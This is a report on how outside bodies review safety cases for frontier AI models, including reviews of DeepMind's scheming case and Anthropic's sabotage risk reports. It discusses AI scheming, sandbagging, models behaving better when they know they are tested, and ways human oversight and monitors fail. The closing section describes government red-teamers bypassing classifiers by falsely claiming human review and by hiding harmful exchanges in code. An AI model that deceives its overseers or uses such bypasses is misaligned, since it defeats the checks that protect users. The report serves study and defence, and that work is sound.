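# Reviewing Safety Cases for Frontier AI: The Independence, Access and Powers a Reviewing Body Needs

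## What a safety case is and what a reviewing body does with it

A safety case is a document in which a system's developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail have written safety cases for decades. Recently, researchers, governments and companies have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI know more about their models than anyone outside the company, and they also profit from releasing them. Writing a safety case requires a developer to set out its reasons for thinking a model is safe in a form that others can check. A reviewing body is any organisation outside the developer that checks the safety case.

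Safety cases developed in response to a series of accidents in energy, petrochemicals and transport between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that companies in these industries had relied on following design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to assess their own systems comprehensively. Defence, aerospace and self-driving car companies adopted safety cases later. An early definition for AI, in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), is a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, began a research programme on safety cases. The International AI Safety Report has since adopted the 2024 definitions, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*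 (2026), which argues that safety cases for AI depart significantly from established practice in the industries that already used them. If so, the record of those industries applies only partly to AI.

### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a new model and claims that it is too weak to help an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could make one for cyberattacks, and most of the steps here come from that template.

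The developer limits the scope of the argument to this version of the model, open over the internet to anyone with an account, with software that watches for misuse. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would fall outside that scope, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Models also get more capable after release, as users find better prompts and build better tools around them. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains of this kind, and the developer must write a new case once the model has made those gains.

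The objective defines "safe enough". In the same sketch, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues prefer to claim only that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk", because nobody can yet measure such a probability reliably and attaching test scores to one would suggest a rigour that the field lacks. Their caution seems right, but it creates a problem for the reviewer, because somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the document under review did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition.

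The argument connects the objective to things people can test. The developer splits cyber risk into familiar kinds of attack and new ones. It then describes the easiest route to harm for the familiar kinds, naming an attacker, a method and a target. In this example, an amateur uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid's software. If the model cannot help with the easiest route, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. As a stand-in for this scenario, the developer uses practice exercises in which the model must find and exploit planted flaws. It claims that neither the model alone nor an amateur using it performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

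Each of these steps depends on a further claim. The list of scenarios has to be complete enough, and the exercises have to resemble real attacks. In a full safety case, which would also cover biological weapons and other dangers, the developer must also show that several risks, each acceptable alone, do not add up to an unacceptable one. The developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so it has to promise to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears and respond in time. Even a claim that a model is too weak to do harm therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release.

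The evidence in this example would include the exercise scores, a comparison with human apprentices, expert opinion on whether the exercises are realistic, and records showing that the testers followed good practice. A low score by itself proves little, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or the exercises may leave out a skill that matters in a real attack. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, meaning a specific doubt that would break a step in the safety case if it proved correct. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of removing such doubts on the developer and assume that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds.

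Inability arguments work only while models are weak. Clymer and colleagues list three other arguments: that control measures would stop a capable model from causing a catastrophe, that the model is trustworthy despite its capability, and that other, credible AI advisers assess it as safe. Some developers already rely on safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping filters and access controls in place against people with basic technical training who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Arguments that safeguards work are harder to support with evidence than arguments that a model is weak. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI conceded in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that researchers could not yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI.

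### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers publish several other documents about safety, and a reviewing body needs to know which kind it has. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The earliest version of Anthropic's framework set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and recent laws in California, New York and the EU have built on frameworks of this type, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. A safety case applies to one system. Its author can use it to show that a model meets the company's framework, but must also explain why meeting the framework keeps the risk acceptable, which means defending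 the thresholds themselves.

A system card accompanies a model's release and reports what testers found. It often implies an argument for safety, but the reader has to reconstruct it. A risk report comes closer to a safety case, because the developer states an overall conclusion about risk and gives its reasons. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and adds a separate analysis if it releases a markedly more capable model between reports. In these reports the company also explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Goemans and colleagues keep benefits out of the safety case and assume that someone else has already weighed them in setting the acceptable level of risk. The reviewer of a risk report may therefore have to judge whether the benefits justify the risks, as well as whether the argument about risk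 is sound.

### Writing, reviewing and deciding

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages in the use of a safety case. The developer writes the case, ideally starting while still designing the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines whether the conclusion follows from the claims and whether the evidence supports them. A decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, then decides whether to train, release or license the system. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues draw this as a loop, in which either the reviewer or the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments.

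In practice, an outside review can finish after the company has made its decision. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The board receives the report only after both have approved it. When the company commissions a full outside review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic intends to work towards completing the review before the board considers the report. The DeepMind reviewers could not even tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release its model.

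Sometimes one body both reviews a safety case and decides whether to accept it. The usual example is a nuclear regulator that must approve the case before it grants a licence. An adviser can report that some steps are sound and others doubtful, and leave the decision to somebody else. A body that also decides must approve or reject the case, so it needs a settled idea of how good a case must be. It will also take the blame for wrongful approvals and needless delays, and developers will lobby it. Nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts, which improves the final document but leaves them judging an argument they helped to shape. For these reasons, a body with both jobs needs somebody to check it, and Buhl and colleagues suggest an appeals process or regular audits.

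Reviewers are easy to confuse with evaluators, auditors and regulators. An evaluator tests models. An auditor, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over developers. In the power-grid example, an evaluator would run the hacking exercises, and an auditor would check that the developer had run them as its records state and had kept the protections it promised. A reviewer would ask whether the scores, even if accurate, are enough to conclude that an amateur could not attack the grid. One organisation can do several of these jobs. AISI, for example, tests models and has offered to look for faults in draft safety arguments, but it is not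 a regulator because it works under voluntary agreements.

### Safety cases compared with fixed rules

Instead of asking for safety cases, a government could write a rule naming the hacking exercises that every model must face and the score that no model may exceed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that such rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. If next year's models can attack systems in ways that the named exercises do not measure, a developer could obey the rule and still release a dangerous model. Under a safety case regime, the developer would have to explain why its tests still capture the danger. This keeps responsibility with the company, which has the best information and the most expertise, and gives it a reason to invent better tests.

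Safety cases are harder for the public to check than rules. Anyone can read a rule and most people can tell whether a company has broken it, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Companies that build products on a frontier model could use the developer's safety case to argue that their own products are safe, but developers do not currently make such cases available, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Enforcement also becomes less consistent because it depends on the regulator's judgement, and a poor case will sometimes pass. Buhl and colleagues think a regulator can make up for some of these losses by publishing its review guidance and explaining individual decisions.

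They are less sure about capture, in which a reviewing body comes to serve the industry it reviews. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of rules than the review of a single case. But a review that depends on judgement leaves more room for favours, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice may come to rely on the industry for its knowledge.

Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the complaint that safety cases can give false assurance, and the support they cite is mostly practitioners' good opinion. They still prefer safety cases to rules for deciding when release poses an unacceptable risk, because AI changes quickly and a handful of wealthy companies can bear the cost. They would add specific rules for better-understood dangers. Schuett and colleagues similarly recommend starting with broad principles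 and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Schuett and colleagues also say their advice depends on several assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them.

That assumption makes a safety case depend heavily on its reviewer. An inspector with modest skills can see whether a model passed a required test, but a safety case reviewed by someone unskilled or compliant gives almost no protection, because its author wants a particular answer and may not notice the gaps. Buhl and colleagues take this as a core lesson of the older industries, where confirmation bias and error have undermined safety cases that no capable body examined. The reviewer's independence, access to information and powers largely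 determine how much protection a safety case gives.

### Four roles

How much of each a body needs depends on its role. The four names below are shorthand and have no standing in law.

In the advisory role, the body examines the safety case and gives its findings to a separate decision-maker, who may act on them or set them aside.

When the reviewing body acts as a gatekeeper, the developer may not proceed until the body has accepted the safety case. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil and gas installations work this way.

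In the challenge role, the body must look for faults in the safety case, and the developer must answer each one. The body can insist on an answer but cannot withhold permission.

In the advocacy role, the body argues one side, either that the system is dangerous or that the public interest requires more. It may write a risk case, in which outsiders argue that the system is unsafe. The decision-maker can then read this alongside the developer's safety case.

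| Role | Who decides | What the developer must do in response | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The developer or a government body | Nothing, unless it has promised to reply | The decision-maker can go ahead, and the body can publish its objections if its terms allow |
| Gatekeeping | The reviewing body | Revise the safety case until the body accepts it, or give up the plan | The developer must wait, and may appeal if the law provides for it |
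| Challenge | The developer or a separate regulator | Answer every fault by fixing it, rebutting it or openly accepting the doubt | The decision-maker receives the objection and the answer together |
| Advocacy | A separate decision-maker who hears both sides | Reply to the opposing argument if the decision-maker asks | The decision-maker weighs the two arguments and chooses |

In practice, reviewing bodies often mix these roles. The reviewer in the AISI loop challenges the case by searching for faults, but also acts partly as a gatekeeper because it can send the case back before the decision-maker sees it. Anthropic gives its own outside reviewers an advisory role, but recommends in the same policy that third parties should eventually determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. A body's role can also change as it gains experience. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers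 and regulators consider setting up provisional bodies that at first mainly advise on safety cases and later take on decision-making powers.

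## How a safety case is reviewed, step by step

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a procedure for reviewing a safety case and applies it to a real one. Six people with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning each worked on the review about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which an argument succeeds only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

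Google DeepMind had published the case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running. The company then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

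The procedure has eight steps, some of which the team carried out in parallel.

| Step | What the reviewer needs | Signs of a poor review |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision | A statement from the developer of what the case is for | The reviewers never say which decision they are judging the case against |
| Pin down the claim, system, environment and period | Definitions, a description of the whole system and its users, and conditions under which the case expires | Two readers of the review could picture different systems |
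| Check the logic | The argument set out claim by claim | The reviewers discuss test scores without asking what follows from them |
| List defeaters | Time for each person to read alone, and the developer's own list of doubts | The list only repeats what the developer had already admitted |
| Map how harm could arise | Safety engineers, and knowledge of how the developer uses the model | Every route to harm comes from the developer's own analysis |
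| Weigh the evidence | Full test designs, pass marks and sample records | The reviewers count tests without asking how much each one adds |
| Build counter-arguments | People willing to argue that the system is unsafe | Objections remain scattered remarks with no evidence behind them |
| Write the finding | Agreement on who receives the finding and who may publish it | A reader cannot tell whether the reviewers rejected the argument or its conclusion |

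### Settling what the case covers

The reviewers first tried to establish which decision the case supported. DeepMind had cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the company's equivalent of a system card), which suggested that the case played a part in the release. But DeepMind's safety framework later described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed fourteen possible purposes, including justifying deployment, offering other researchers a template and heading off regulation. Without an answer, they held the case to the standard of a deployment decision. Some of their complaints, such as the absence of formal engineering records, matter less if DeepMind meant the case as research.

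The main claim was also unclear. In the diagram of its argument, DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm at all, but in the text it mostly discussed severe harm through scheming, and in the abstract it wrote only "almost certainly incapable". A claim about all severe harm would need a much longer argument that also covered accidents and human misuse.

DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that society has not decided, so the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. For their review, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this threshold on New York's RAISE Act and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. A reviewer who has to invent a threshold may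 end up judging a claim the developer never made.

A reviewer also needs to know what the "system" is. DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself, whereas a model used inside a company also has instructions, memory, software tools, monitors and people who approve its actions. The reviewers drew their own diagram of such a system, with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered one of them. They also could not determine the deployment environment, because DeepMind wrote only of "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

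DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. The case relied on the model lacking situational awareness and the planning ability needed for stealth. But these abilities also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be trying to improve them during those months. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to name in advance the events that would invalidate the case, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or a new group of users.

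### Checking the logic and listing doubts

Two reviewers each took one half of the argument, examined every step and then criticised the other's work. They recorded each doubt as a defeater attached to the claim it threatened. The published list has twenty defeaters, half of which DeepMind had raised itself. The reviewers thought this openness compared well with most public justifications for releasing a model. However, DeepMind had not estimated how much risk these doubts left or explained why that risk was acceptable. It had said only that it expected the case to hold in the near future.

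Some defeaters concerned missing steps. DeepMind attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, makes the same criticism of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. That template rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence. When the linking argument is missing, a reviewer can confirm that every result is accurate without asking whether it is relevant to the claim.

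The reviewers paid most attention to DeepMind's claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm, so it set the bar for dangerous stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It described its support for the claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past.

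They then looked for counter-examples and found two. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither company had to hide anything to cause this damage, because each had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

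CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could answer that oversight is better at stopping sabotage than at catching mistakes. But if ordinary checks missed a harmful change made by accident, someone who intended harm might have got the same change through without much stealth. One sound counter-example is enough to defeat a claim that something cannot happen. This one shows that DeepMind needed a better reason for setting the bar so high, not that Gemini could cause such harm.

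The reviewers recommend that everyone read the case alone before the team discusses it, so that the first opinion voiced does not steer the rest. In their first reading, members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of the problems. At the end of the project, the team went back to its notes from that reading, a check that a reviewing body can copy with almost no effort, and found several points it had never followed up. One was whether DeepMind had made an inability argument at all, since a case that relies on human oversight looks more like an argument that control measures would stop the model.

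### Working out how harm could arise

Reviewers should write their own account of how things could go wrong before studying the developer's. The DeepMind team worked out four routes in detail, some leading directly to severe harm and others weakening Google's safety systems in ways that could make a later model more dangerous. Safety systems can weaken even without a misaligned model, because staff who rely too heavily on AI can gradually lose their understanding of the systems they are supposed to supervise. The team also described routes that begin with an employee's mistake, such as giving a model far more access than its task requires.

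These routes require neither stealth nor situational awareness. If DeepMind's claim covered all severe harm, as its diagram stated, the routes contradicted the premise that severe harm requires both. They would not contradict a claim restricted to scheming. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments covering the other routes.

A reviewer can also use this exercise to decide how demanding to be. Car engineers combine the severity of a possible harm, people's exposure to it and the chance of controlling it, and require stricter evidence as the danger rises. DeepMind had not made this assessment. The reviewers rated severity as high, exposure as potentially high and control as uncertain, and concluded that the case needed the kind of rigour that car makers and aircraft builders reserve for their most dangerous systems.

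*Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls a safety case without such groundwork "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision the company has already made. It proposes a hazard log, in which the developer records each possible source of harm, what it has done about it and how much risk remains. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk. In the UK, the usual test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developers already publish some of the material for a log in system cards and test reports. DeepMind had described three threats, sabotage of code, of research and of decisions, and the reviewers considered this description a useful but informal start.

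### Weighing the evidence

A failed test supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would be less likely to fail. The strength of this support is measured by the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C), the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true divided by its probability if C is false. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and a stealthy model would fail it 60 per cent of the time because the test also requires long-term planning. The ratio is then 1.5, so a failure only slightly supports the claim that the model lacks stealth.

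The number of tests can also be misleading. In nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. If those nine tests were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 38, but because they are versions of the same test, together they may be worth little more than one. The reviewers found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two others counted weakly against it.

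The reviewers graded the support in words instead of publishing ratios of this kind, because the probabilities would have been guesses and the tests overlapped. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They gave weak support to the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use, which is the claim a deployment decision would depend on. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, but it gave no argument for ruling this out. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it more carefully, though the grades themselves were of little direct use. They suggest doing it if time permits, which seems right for a small team.

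### Building counter-arguments

By this point a reviewer may have dozens of doubts. The DeepMind team combined the most serious into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not justified its conclusion. A counter-case claims less than a risk case because it does not have to show that the system will cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is sceptical of risk cases, because people in the field designed them to replace safety cases and the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

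One counter-case was against DeepMind's reliance on tests. Safety engineers often want the probability of a failure that could cause severe harm to be around one in a billion, and a developer would need billions of trials without a failure to show this by testing alone. Another was against the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would check the model's work or who could stop the model, and people reviewing large amounts of AI output get tired and trust it too readily. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

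The remaining counter-case was that no set of tests on a finished model is enough. Test results for one version may not hold after an update, and the company also needs trustworthy testing equipment, competent staff and managers who will resist commercial pressure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a similar point in its main criticism, that AI researchers write safety cases after development to justify release, while engineers in other industries maintain them from the start of design until they retire the system. Engineers test how an aircraft engine part withstands a bird strike, but their argument that the engine is safe also depends on choices they made throughout its design. For a model, the equivalent would include what the developer removed from the training data and how it chose its training methods. A developer that starts its case after training can report only that it looked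 for problems and found none.

The criticism applies more to the worked examples than to the theory behind them. Feakins and his colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss earlier stages of development. Neither critique shows that longer and fuller cases would make AI safer. Both come largely from safety engineers, so their agreement partly reflects shared training.

They also leave a practical disagreement about numbers. The DeepMind reviewers ask developers to set numerical targets and estimate the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* expects many of the quantitative methods used for such estimates to work poorly for frontier AI, and Goemans and colleagues avoided them for similar reasons. For now, a reviewing body should require a reason for accepting each remaining doubt, but be more lenient about missing targets or estimates.

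### Writing the finding

In the final report, the reviewers should set out their analysis and say whether the argument is valid. The report's length and readership depend on who commissioned the review. The DeepMind reviewers tried to show that Gemini was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case. They found important gaps, which they blamed more on the state of the field than on the company, and they did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous. Reviewers who try to show that a system is unsafe find more faults, but they should check that each fault affects the conclusion.

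Their review also shows how working at a distance from the developer adds to reviewers' work. The team saw on first reading that the case was incomplete, and with closer contact it could have returned the case at once and asked for the missing material. Instead, it spent part of its four person-months writing a definition of harm, a description of the system and an account of how harm could arise, all of which it thought the developer should have supplied.

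*Lessons from External Review* recommends that a new reviewing body put its most experienced person in charge and choose the others to fit the case, which may call for people who have built tests or worked in another safety-critical industry. Newcomers can practise on a small case that another team has already reviewed and compare their findings. The safety case should name the company as its author, not an individual employee, so that criticism does not become personal and responsibility stays with the organisation. Developers should publish as much of the argument as they can. When they withhold evidence, they should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on the review, also helped to devise Assurance 2.0, so the review's favourable assessment of that method needs support from teams with no stake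 in it.

### What METR asked Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without help, has worked much more closely with a developer, reviewing three of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first assessed the risk of sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described that assessment as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose.

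For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted draft of its risk report, a critical review by one of its own teams and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR also commented on whether the redactions were justified. It then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which listed assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. For example, METR assumed that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, and that METR knew of every unusual feature that might make the model more capable.

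METR followed up on five subjects. One was the reasoning that the models write out before they answer, which people and software monitor for signs of trouble. This reasoning is less reliable evidence if the developer's training discouraged the models from writing certain thoughts. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only read the report or accepted the first answer would have missed this.

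Other checks were weaker. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether they would answer the same way. It had spoken to only one by the time it published, and that employee did not substantially contradict the company's answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next, though these estimates supported the claim that the new models were not dramatically more capable.

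An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, but the totals are not directly comparable because METR also added some new ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low and thought the report's evidence was sufficient to support this. Its main reservation was that Anthropic relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning and test behaviour as evidence of their goals.

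METR was less satisfied in March 2026, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided an unredacted report and an internal review, and it answered more than two dozen questions. Although METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, it called several of the supporting claims weak. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's first major objection was that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a small staff survey.

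Some of the private answers changed METR's assessment. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. After learning about further scans and human checks, METR reduced its objection from significant to minor, even though it also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that flaws in one experiment had probably made the model look better at carrying out hidden tasks than it was. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

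METR also checked the conditions under which Anthropic said its conclusion would extend to future models. It thought Anthropic had left one out, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If this condition did not hold, Anthropic's argument about sabotage at other developers would be much less convincing.

### A weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

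The third review, published in May 2026, was the most critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, where the danger is that a model could do scientists' work and greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. The model was too capable for most of the company's tests to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

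METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in that survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so respondents who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 45 per cent would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 respondents at first chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, the follow-up could only make the result less worrying. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure on the respondents, but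 it had read only summaries of the conversations.

Staff also read at the start of the survey that it would help rule a higher level of risk in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR already doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments on software developers.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. A model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction of research could still accelerate AI development enormously, so showing that full automation is out of reach does not show that the risk is low. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that those fields would be automated later than AI research. METR thought they likely would be, but said the claim needed an explicit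 argument.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because in the months since release there had been no credible public report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR in effect reached two verdicts: one on the argument, which is whether the developer's evidence and reasoning establish the conclusion, and one on the system, which is whether it is safe enough given everything the reviewer knows. The DeepMind reviewers gave a verdict only on the argument, because they had little evidence about Gemini beyond what the company had published. A reviewing body should give both verdicts whenever it can and explain the basis for each.

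A decision-maker told only that the reviewers agree with the developer may overlook the importance of timing. METR was reassured partly by months of public use, and that evidence doesn't exist before a release. A body that had to approve Opus 4.6 before its release would have had to rely on the company's argument and whatever tests it could run itself. A favourable verdict on a system also goes out of date sooner than a criticism of the developer's methods. METR pointed out that its agreement did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, but a badly designed survey will be just as uninformative about the next model if the company uses it again.

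METR's own ratings blur the distinction. METR calls an issue "critical" only if the flaw is severe enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion. It gave no issue this rating in May, but wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues as critical. The faults in the survey received a milder label because other evidence suggested that the model was safe. A new body could avoid this by grading each flaw on how much it weakens the developer's argument, and reporting separately whether other evidence makes up for it.

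METR wrote two versions of this review and sent both to Anthropic in April. The terms of the pilot allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it did not. According to METR's (2026) summary, the original version treated the way Anthropic had presented its evidence as a significant issue. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance that it did below 50 per cent and one did not answer.

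METR then updated its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this. It removed the issue, along with a minor one about leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. That left no complaints about how Anthropic had presented its evidence. Both of METR's verdicts stayed the same, because rewording the summary could not make the survey more informative. METR recommends that readers use the original review, because it assesses the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

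## The advisory role: findings without the power to decide

An advisory body can only influence decisions that others make. Its influence depends largely on who sees the advice and whether the recipient has to reply. The weakest arrangement is private advice to a developer or a minister. Publishing the advice gives it more influence, because outsiders can then compare it with what the recipient does. The strongest arrangement also requires the recipient to accept or reject the published advice and give reasons.

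### Private advice and AISI

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the policy paper that launched AISI, states that the institute will not designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. Voluntary agreements with developers often let AISI test models before release. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025). AISI gives much of its advice in private, and outsiders cannot always tell which models it has tested. When an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

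The best public evidence that developers act on AISI's findings comes from the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and AISI would attack it again.

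AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its products, changed how it enforced its rules, or retrained the classifiers that flag dangerous content. In several cases, AISI had found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to build a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Its attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

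Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) contains similar examples. Government testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in code. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The company does not separate AISI's findings from those of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so AISI's contribution is unclear.

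Both companies published these accounts on the same day, and both had an interest in showing that cooperation works. The two governments have added little independent confirmation. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts, as does NIST, the US standards agency. Still, the changes are specific enough to be credible, and Anthropic's redesign must have taken some effort.

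These were tests of safeguards, though, and a developer can fix a flawed classifier and still launch on time. A body that reviews safety cases may reach a less welcome finding, that the argument for releasing a model fails, and the developer may then have to postpone the launch. Neither company describes delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's findings.

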